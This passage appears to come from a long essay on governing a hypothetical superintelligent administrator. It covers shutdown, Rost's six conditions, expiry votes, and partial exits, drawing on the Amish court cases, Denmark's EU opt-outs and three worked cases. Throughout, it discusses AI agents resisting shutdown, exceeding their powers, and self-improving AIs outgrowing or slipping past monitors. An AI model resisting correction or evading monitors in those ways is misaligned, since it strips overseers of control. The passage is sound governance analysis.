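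Another commenter points out that the terms of a negotiated end depend on what happens if the talks fail. Countries now bargain knowing that war is a last resort. If the night watchman prevents war, they need another fallback. Under the consensus rule, failed talks leave the night watchman in charge, so countries that like the arrangement can wait, and the others have to offer them something to end it. The commenter thinks that existing property rights without war might be a reasonable fallback on Earth. A fallback is harder to find for resources in space that nobody owns yet, and settling the question in advance would mean deciding many of the things that the proposal is meant to postpone.

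After a vote to retire the administrator, someone also has to shut down its systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI agents, cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that shutting down an agent may be impractical if the losses would be large or if the agent can resist. Someone may also have to stop each of its sub-agents separately. The framework would record when the agent's legal authority ends and when it actually stops, and measure the time between them. An administrator's overseers could practise shutting down one of its systems at a time. If they found a long delay, they would know that a vote might not be enough.

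### Rost's six conditions

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligence could ever hold even limited political authority legitimately. The imagined system has a narrow task, such as monitoring existential risks. Human institutions keep all other powers, can override or dissolve the system, and must periodically reauthorise it. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job. It would have to meet six conditions:

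- Legitimacy: it can justify its decisions with reasons that the people it governs can assess.
- Accountability: it has to explain its actions to a body that can impose consequences.
- Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down.
- Non-domination: people can effectively contest its decisions, so that it has no uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if it never uses that power.
- Subsidiarity: it acts only on problems that lower levels of government cannot handle.
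- Resilience: the rest of the political system still works if it fails.

Rost concludes that the system would fail on legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience, however it was built. Better institutions might fix the failures on subsidiarity and resilience. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the system's task, and several AIs could check each other so that a single failure would not be fatal. Rost thinks the failures on legitimacy and non-domination call for new political theory, because existing theory assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Accountability and corrigibility could improve with technical progress, although nobody has yet shown how to keep a system correctable once it is capable enough to resist.

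If people cannot understand a superintelligence's reasoning, they cannot assess its justifications, judge its performance or know when to contest its decisions, so legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would weaken together. A central bank's reasoning may also be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its governors and decline to reappoint them.

Dependence on a shared ability matters more than the weakness of any single check. If three independent checks each miss one abuse in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all of them. If all three depend on the same ability, and that ability is missing in one case out of ten, one abuse in ten gets past them all, a hundred times as many.

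The result may be built into the framework. Rost takes the conditions from democratic theory and applies them to a system defined as far beyond human understanding, so the failure on legitimacy is not very surprising. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results. For example, central banks largely satisfy accountability, while an algorithm used in American criminal sentencing does badly on legitimacy. This shows that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could pass. The explanation of why the checks fail together is more valuable than the verdict and does not depend on it.

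Rost probably overstates how much people need to understand, since checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. If an administrator refuses a departure because a laboratory has a banned pathogen in its freezer, an inspector can open the freezer without following the administrator's reasoning. Rost suggests confining such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results, but preventing catastrophes fits that description poorly. If the administrator refuses 10,000 departures and no plague follows, the refusals may have saved everyone or may have been unnecessary. This is a good reason to require the administrator to base refusals on physical evidence that others can inspect, rather than on predictions about what a group will want in twenty years.

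The companion paper *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that oversight weakens most where overseers must follow the reasoning they are reviewing, and less where they can intervene from outside. A rule that switches the administrator off on a fixed date does not require anyone to understand the administrator's reasoning. Rost also treats failing any one condition as enough to reject a proposal, while conceding that existing institutions do not meet all six perfectly. A designer choosing between a flawed administrator and a serious risk of engineered plagues would need to know how badly each option failed.

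### Keeping collective exit possible

An administrator's authority could expire unless people renewed it. Rost's example is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Modern emergency powers have often lasted much longer than the emergencies. Rost thinks the Roman limit worked because the dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other Romans, lived among them, and would have suffered for breaking the rule.

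With an expiry date, those who want to keep the administrator must win a vote, rather than those who want to retire it. Under the consensus rule for retirement, a single power can keep the administrator running, and if renewal required consensus, a single power could end it. Requiring a two-thirds vote for renewal would avoid both problems. However, voters may renew automatically because they fear losing protection against plagues the day the administrator expires. Its duties should therefore expire separately, starting with those furthest from preventing catastrophes, and a replacement should be ready before the last ones lapse. Humans should also hold the licences that the administrator's computers need to run, because otherwise it would lose nothing by ignoring its expiry date.

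Splitting control makes it harder for one faulty system to trap everybody. *A night-watchman ASI* suggests that the United States and China could each build a night watchman if they could not agree on a single one. China's would oversee America and its allies, and America's would oversee the rest of the world. Neither government could easily use its own system against its own people, but everyone would live under a system built by a rival. The proposal leaves open what would happen if the two disagreed, for instance about an invasion of Taiwan.

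One commenter would rather give the systems separate territories and let people move between them. This would restore ordinary exit, so an abusive administrator would lose residents, but a dangerous group could also choose the more lenient system. To avoid a global tyranny, the commenter accepts that some AIs might escape into space this way, which is a serious risk if a single escape could be catastrophic. *A night-watchman ASI* also considers splitting one night watchman into parts, with one deciding what to do, another checking that the decision is within the watchman's powers, and another carrying it out. In every version, systems trained with similar methods could share a fault or cooperate against the people they govern, so their builders should use different methods and let outsiders compare the results.

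The remaining approach is to keep people able to govern without the administrator. They would need human inspectors, courts and officials who do real work every year, copies of essential records that the administrator cannot alter, and hospitals and power grids that can run without it. Rost expects this ability to fade. Legislatures that see the administrator doing well will hand it more tasks, and in a crisis it may exceed its powers and get approval afterwards. Keeping humans in practice would be expensive, and they would make mistakes that the administrator would avoid. They would probably also be worse at finding hidden laboratories, so they might still need a simpler AI for that.

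Preserving human capacity deserves the most money of the three approaches, because the other two depend on it. Voters who cannot run basic services without the administrator will always renew it, and having two administrators is little better than having one if people cannot manage without at least one of them. Human capacity also strengthens people's position if talks about retiring the administrator fail. None of the three approaches would defeat an administrator that was already willing and able to resist, so they have to be in place while it still obeys. A region could test itself for a month each year by switching off everything the administrator does except guarding against catastrophes. If the region could not manage, its government should stop handing over new tasks until it could.

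## Partial exits compared on three worked cases

A panel that hears a disputed departure can keep the group fully bound, release it from everything, or order a partial exit, which leaves it bound only by the common core. A milder arrangement is an opt-out from one named rule. Governments have granted and refused opt-outs for decades, so there is a record of how they go wrong.

### The Amish exemptions

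The Amish are a Christian group who mostly farm, keep apart from the modern world, and do without cars, telephones and television. In the late 1960s, Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three Amish fathers kept their children at home after the eighth grade, at 14 or 15, because they believed that high school would endanger the children's salvation. A county court fined them $5 each.

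The fathers won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). The majority held that a state may override a religious claim only for interests "of the highest order and those not otherwise served". This standard resembles two of the tests for a core rule, that the harm is grave and that no milder measure would prevent it. Wisconsin's superintendent had rejected a milder measure used in Pennsylvania, which let Amish teenagers attend a vocational school for three hours a week and work on the family farm the rest of the time. He did not accept this as an equivalent education.

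The exemption covered only one or two years of school. Justice White, who agreed with the result, wrote that the case would have been very different if the Amish had refused all schooling. He added in a footnote that a substantial threat to public safety would also have changed the analysis, and cited a 1905 decision that upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination. Even a sincere religious objection is therefore a much weaker claim against a rule that protects other people.

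*Yoder* would be a poor model for deciding who may leave an AI administrator. The Amish relied on three centuries of history, and the majority said few other groups could show the same. It also wrote that someone who rejected modern values for philosophical reasons, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would have no claim under the religion clauses. A new community that avoids AI for secular reasons would fail both tests, however harmless it was. An exit right should depend on how much harm a group could do to outsiders, which has little to do with its age or theology.

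The children's wishes received little attention. Only one of the three, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she agreed with her parents. Justice Douglas dissented in part because he wanted the courts to hear the other two. He cited a Pennsylvania church that had lost 30% of its members, and reports of up to 50% elsewhere. If so many leave, the exemption shapes the education of a lot of people who will not spend their lives among the Amish.

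The Amish lost when the dispute was about tax. Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, employed other Amish but paid no Social Security tax because his faith required the Amish to look after their own old and needy. The tax authorities billed him for more than $27,000. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court majority accepted that the tax conflicted with his religion but worried about "myriad exceptions" for other faiths. It reasoned that the tax system could not function if, for example, pacifists could withhold the share of their taxes that pays for the army. The majority also thought that exempting an employer would impose his religion on his workers.

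Justice Stevens agreed that Lee should lose, but he pointed out that exempting the Amish would probably save money for Social Security, because they would also give up their benefits. Congress had already exempted self-employed Amish on these terms. The Social Security Administration (2021) lists the usual criteria for an exempt sect, which must have existed continuously since the end of 1950, provide for its dependent members and object to insurance. Congress later extended the exemption to employees. *Exemptions for Members of Certain Religious Groups* (Social Security Administration, 2005) states that it covers wages paid after 1988 if employer and employee belong to the same group and both have approved exemptions. This largely answers the worry that an exemption would impose the employer's religion on workers, since each worker has to apply.

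The 1950 date excludes people who might invent a religion to avoid tax, but also every sincere group founded since. When someone returns to Social Security, their earnings from before and during the exemption do not count towards benefits, according to the Social Security Administration's *Services of Individuals Exempt From Social Security Taxes* (2004). Someone who leaves the Amish at 40 therefore has no credit towards benefits, which gives people a reason to stay in a community they want to leave. An administrator could let them buy back the missing years in instalments.

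### The EU's opt-outs

Danish voters rejected the EU's Maastricht Treaty in June 1992. The other members kept Denmark in by exempting it from the euro, from defence cooperation, and from much of the cooperation on police, courts and immigration. EUR-Lex's *Opting out* describes such exemptions as a way of avoiding a general stalemate.

The European Union's *Protocol (No 22) on the position of Denmark* (2012) sets out Denmark's terms for justice and defence. Denmark has no vote on most justice measures, is not bound by them, and pays only administrative costs. In return, it does not stop the others from going ahead. Like the Amish, Denmark gives up benefits along with burdens, so its absence does relatively little harm to the others.

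Some of the lost benefits were important. In 2015 Danish voters refused to replace the justice opt-out with a right to join measures one at a time, and on 1 May 2017 Denmark had to leave Europol, the EU's police agency. A replacement deal let Danish police exchange data with Europol but not search its databases. *Declaration by Jean-Claude Juncker, Donald Tusk and the Prime Minister of Denmark* says the deal depended on Denmark staying in the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks, and accepting the authority of the EU's court.

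Danish officers now have to ask a Danish-speaking member of Europol's staff to look things up for them. Lars Løkke Rasmussen, who negotiated the deal as prime minister and is now foreign minister, admitted in June that he had known it might "rust" as policing became more digital (B.T., *Regeringen åbner for afstemning om retsforbeholdet*, 2026). He raised the possibility of another referendum. In August the prime minister said the government had no plans for one (B.T., *Mette F.: Vi har ingen planer om folkeafstemning om retsforbeholdet*, 2026). AI changes faster than police databases, so any partial exit from an AI-administered order needs a date on which both sides review its terms.

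Denmark may give up its opt-outs at any time if it accepts all the relevant measures then in force. It gave up the defence opt-out after a referendum on 1 June 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (Mohamedani, 2026, *From opt-out to opt-in*). Leaving is much less risky for a group that can return this easily.

The arrangement that Danish voters rejected in 2015 included a useful rule. If Denmark refused an update to a measure it had joined, and the other participants could not operate the measure as a result, Denmark would have two months to accept the update or leave the measure. It might also have to pay the direct costs of leaving. An administrator could use the same rule for a shared service, such as a payment system. It should not use the rule for the common core, because a group could then leave a ban on engineering plagues and be free to engineer them.

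The Netherlands asked for an opt-out from the EU's asylum rules in September 2024 and did not get one. A European Commission spokesman had said the week before, "You don't opt out of adopted legislation in the EU" (BNN Bloomberg, *Netherlands asks EU to opt out of migration and asylum pact*, 2024). The Dutch minister conceded that this would require changing the EU's treaties, which nobody was planning to do. The Netherlands had also voted for the rules, as Liboreiro (2024) pointed out in *Netherlands requests opt-out clause from EU asylum rules*.

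The other objection was that the burden would fall on neighbouring countries. DW expected that people turned away by the Netherlands would probably stay in Belgium or Germany. Harm to neighbours is a good reason to refuse, but the EU has not applied it consistently, because Denmark's opt-out also covers asylum. Denmark asked while the other members still needed its agreement to a treaty, but they needed nothing from the Netherlands when it made its request. The terms of exit should be in place before anyone applies, so that a harmless group with no bargaining power does not have to depend on timing.

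### Arrangements that remove more danger

An opt-out does not make a dangerous group less dangerous. Handing over its weapons and equipment reduces the danger until the group rebuilds them, and inspectors can watch for rebuilding after the handover.

Staged release gives a group its freedoms in steps. A few years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence that the group is safe, though probation is better at finding cheats. If inspectors have a 50% chance each year of catching a group that hides equipment, they will catch it within five years about 97% of the time. Each step should therefore depend on something inspectors can check, such as the destruction of a stock of pathogens, rather than on a period of good behaviour.

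Jordan Stone, who argued that settling other stars would probably end in disaster, has since looked for remedies. Stone thinks disaster becomes inevitable when space contains many powerful civilisations that go their separate ways, and that removing any of these conditions reduces the danger.

Stone considers limiting power by capping what any civilisation may own at less than it would need to cause a galactic disaster. An enforcer with more resources than anyone else would uphold the cap, which might be one star system or a million, depending on physics that nobody yet understands. The cap would help against a disaster that takes enormous energy, as vacuum decay might, but not against one that starts small, such as a self-replicating weapon. Civilisations could also pool what they own, so if a disaster took the energy of 100 stars and the cap were ten, ten civilisations could cause it together.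 Stone also worries that the enforcer might become corrupt or cause the disaster itself. A limit on computing power is a similar cap on Earth, and companies could get around it by pooling too.

Stone also considers having fewer independent civilisations. Machines could harvest energy from other stars without anyone living there, or people could live in virtual worlds that machines maintain, with no way to affect anything outside. These people would have to be digital minds. Stone thinks such minds are possible, but notes that others, such as the philosopher David Pearce, do not.

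Isolation in a virtual world would remove nearly all the danger to outsiders, but people who cannot affect the outside world also cannot call for help if whoever runs the machines mistreats them. A very slow channel might solve this. The genome of a coronavirus has about 30,000 letters, or 60,000 bits, so a channel carrying ten bits a month would take 500 years to send it. But ten bits are enough to pick one of about 1,000 prepared messages, including "let us out". Several independent bodies should receive the messages, because the operator might ignore them.

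People who want to live in the physical world could take an AI monitor with them. Commenters on Stone's original argument proposed that such monitors stop settlers from doing anything catastrophic, much as Forethought's nightwatchman would. Stone quotes a gentler suggestion, a monitor that deletes everything irrelevant it sees and whose only power is to alert others. That could work well in a city whose neighbours can respond within a day, but it would be little use at another star, where the alert would take years to reach anyone.

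| Arrangement | Danger removed | Freedom kept | Ease of verification | Likely way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from a named rule | None | Full on that rule, none on the others | Easy | Too many people claim it, or neighbours bear the cost |
| Self-rule under a common core | Most, if inspectors can get in | High | Moderate; small laboratories are hard to find | The administrator keeps adding to the core |
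| Monitor that travels with the leavers | Nearly all, while it works | High in daily life, but nobody can overrule the monitor | Hard after departure | A hidden flaw, or an AI that outgrows it |
| Surrender of dangerous capabilities | High until the group rebuilds them | High | Good for warheads and large computing sites, poor for vials | Hidden stocks |
| Ceiling on resources | High for dangers that need scale, otherwise none | Moderate | Easy for large sites | Groups pool resources, or technology gets cheaper |
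| Isolation in a virtual world | Nearly all | High inside, none outside | Moderate; inspectors can concentrate on the channel | The operator neglects or abuses the inhabitants |
| Staged release on probation | Little by itself | Grows with each stage | Easy for equipment, poor for intentions | The group waits to cheat, or the administrator never ends the probation |

*The ratings are rough judgements.*

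Most departures need a combination of partial exits. The figures for the three groups below are invented but detailed enough to show how the choices depend on one another.

### A farming community of 5,000 that rejects all AI

This community has no laboratories and almost no computers, so it needs neither a long notice period nor a probation. It should get self-rule under the common core as soon as somebody has sorted out its land titles and records.

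Humans should do the inspections, because an AI inspector would defeat the purpose of leaving. The community is harmless, but an outsider might set up a laboratory in a rented barn there because nobody would expect to find one. One unannounced visit a year should be enough. Farms without mains electricity are fairly easy to inspect, since even a small cluster of AI chips needs a generator or a lot of solar panels. Suppliers of laboratory equipment could also report any deliveries to the area.

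The community would pay no general tax and receive no general benefits, as under the Amish exemption, but it would pay fees for the roads and hospitals it used. It should not have to prove that its objection to AI is religious. It would still have to observe a quarantine during a deadly pandemic, because an infected farmer could carry the disease to the next town.

The administrator can promise to keep its devices off the community's land and to leave decisions about its members to humans, but it can't promise that AI will never affect them, because AI will help set the price of their grain and may design the medicines they buy.

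Children are the hardest part of this case. If about 100 turn 18 each year and leave at the rate Douglas cited for a Pennsylvania church, 30 a year will need to adapt to a world full of AI. The community should therefore teach them to read, write and calculate, and let each teenager talk privately with a human from outside. Those who leave could get a year of training and full credit towards benefits. At $50,000 each, this would cost $1.5 million a year. The administrator should pay, because if the community paid, it would have a reason to discourage its children from leaving.

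### A city with biology laboratories and a data centre

Suppose a city of two million people has voted by the required majority to leave. It has 30 biology laboratories, three of which could make a pandemic pathogen, and a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

| Matter | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Schools, taxes, courts and police | The city takes them over on a fixed date | A dispute about one freezer should not hold up two million people |
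| Three high-risk laboratories | They hand over listed pathogens and the equipment for making them before their release | One hidden vial is enough to regrow a stock, so equipment matters as much as samples |
| The other 27 laboratories | They carry on, with occasional inspections, and buy DNA from suppliers who screen orders | Most biology threatens nobody |
| Vaccines and medicines | The administrator supplies whatever the city can no longer make, for no more than it would have cost the city | The restriction protects outsiders, so they should pay for it |
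| Districts that voted to stay | They may remain under the administrator | The city's majority can't leave on their behalf |
| Inspection terms | Both sides review them every two years | New vaccines may make some checks unnecessary |

At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the data centre's 10,000 chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations for a training run in about 28 hours. A notice period or a monthly inspection would be useless against this.

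The city's hospitals and power grid may depend on some of its chips, so instead of giving them all up, it could keep 100 for these purposes with no lock. Those 100 chips would need about 116 days to reach the same total, so inspectors visiting monthly would notice in time. The other 9,900 would stay in the data centre and run on licences that expire every 12 hours. They could complete less than half of a banned run before a licence expired, and inspectors would renew it only if the records from the last period were in order. The city would lose money if the inspectors withheld a renewal unfairly, but nobody in hospital would die, so the licences would be much less useful for blackmail.

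A monitor that can only raise an alarm would suit the data centre. It could check the records continuously without passing on anything about the city's ordinary business. Human inspectors would still have to visit, partly to confirm that the monitor covered all the chips.

If the city shut the inspectors out, the licences would lapse within half a day. The laboratories have no equivalent mechanism, which is another reason for them to disarm before their release.

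### Settlers with a self-improving AI

The last group wants to leave for Alpha Centauri with an AI that can redesign itself. Most of the arrangements in the table fail here. If the settlers surrendered dangerous equipment, their AI could design replacements. A ceiling on resources would need someone to enforce it at Alpha Centauri. Probation would be pointless because nobody could call the ship back. The settlers should go only if they take a monitor that can stop a catastrophe on the spot.

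Suppose that the colony has a yearly risk of one in 100,000 of causing a catastrophe that reaches everyone. If the monitor stops 99% of such catastrophes, one in 100 still gets through, and the yearly risk falls to

1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000.

This holds only while the monitor stays ahead of the settlers' AI. If the monitor starts out eight times as capable, or three doublings ahead, but takes 18 months to double its capability while the AI takes 12, the lead will be gone after nine years. The journey takes more than 40 years at a tenth of the speed of light. The settlers' AI should therefore improve itself only after the monitor has made an equivalent improvement and checked the new design.

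A flaw that all monitors share is harder to deal with. Suppose 1,000 colonies leave with copies of the same monitor. If the monitors work as intended, the chance that some colony causes a catastrophe within a century is about 1%. If every copy has a flaw that lets the settlers' AIs get past it, each colony's yearly risk goes back to one in 100,000, and the chance over the century rises to 63%. With a one in ten chance that the design has such a flaw, the overall figure is about 7%. Nearly all of that comes from the flaw, so making the monitors ten times better at everything else would only reduce it to about 6%.

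Giving different colonies different monitors would not solve this problem. With ten designs, each guarding 100 colonies and each with its own one in ten chance of a flaw, the chance of a catastrophe over the century is about 10%, slightly worse than with a single design, because one unguarded group is enough to cause one. Putting two monitors of different designs on every ship would help more. If their flaws are independent, both fail only one time in a hundred, and that chance drops below 1%. Real designs would share some methods and builders' assumptions, so the improvement would be smaller.

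A flaw could also make the monitors dangerous, as Forethought concedes about identical nightwatchmen. Stone makes a similar point about putting the same program in charge of every star system. Since the copies would all behave in roughly the same way, the chance of disaster would be close to either zero or one. Using different designs in different colonies would at least make it unlikely that every colony fell at once.

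A second monitor could also become a tyrant. Either monitor should be able to pause an act that looks catastrophic, but stronger measures, such as seizing equipment, should require both. The settlers' engineers should examine both monitors before launch. After that, any change to the monitors' duties should require both the settlers and Earth to agree, even though an exchange of messages takes more than eight years. Otherwise the settlers could abolish the duties, or a bad government on Earth could change them to take over the colony.

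If the settlers refuse any monitor, their request to leave should be denied for now. They could have self-rule somewhere in the solar system, where inspectors can reach them, and apply again when defences improve. Letting them go without the self-improving AI would not be enough, because their descendants could build one.

### Whether a partial exit is really an exit

The settlers might well say that they had not left at all. They would have considerable freedom to make their own laws about property, family and religion, and the monitor would interfere only to prevent things that nobody has a right to do to strangers. But they could never overrule the monitor, so by Rost's standard of non-domination they would still be under the administrator's power. It would be more honest to describe the arrangement to them as self-government under guard than as independence.

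The farmers have much less to complain about, since they would see an inspector about once a year. The city is somewhere between the two, and Denmark's experience suggests it should worry that it will end up following rules that others write. Denmark has no vote on new measures that build on the Schengen rules, but it has six months to decide whether to adopt each one. If it refuses one, the protocol provides that the members will "consider appropriate measures". The Council of the EU notes that Denmark implements the Schengen rules fully.

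People who leave should therefore keep a say in the common core. A veto would be dangerous, because one group could block a ban on a newly discovered pathogen. A better rule would let the administrator's human overseers add an urgent prohibition immediately, but it would expire for departed groups after a year unless most of those groups approve it or an independent panel finds it still necessary.

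The opposite complaint is that partial exits weaken the remaining rules. The farmers may shelter someone else's laboratory, the city may hide a vial, and every approval encourages more applications, as the court feared in *Lee*. These risks are real, but refusing partial exits is also risky, because some groups will break away in secret or by force, and nobody will inspect them.

Suppose that 100 cities want to leave. Each city that leaves has a yearly risk of one in a million with inspections and one in 10,000 without them. For simplicity, assume that a city that stays has no risk. If all 100 leave under inspection, the total risk is about one in 10,000 a year. If the administrator refuses them all and one leaves anyway without inspections, the total risk is the same. Partial exit is therefore safer here if refusal would lead more than one of the 100 cities to leave anyway.

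The result is different for the settlers, because a starship is difficult to build in secret and an administrator that controls the launch sites could probably stop any launch. Refusing to allow ships without a monitor would therefore push few settlers, if any, into leaving unguarded.
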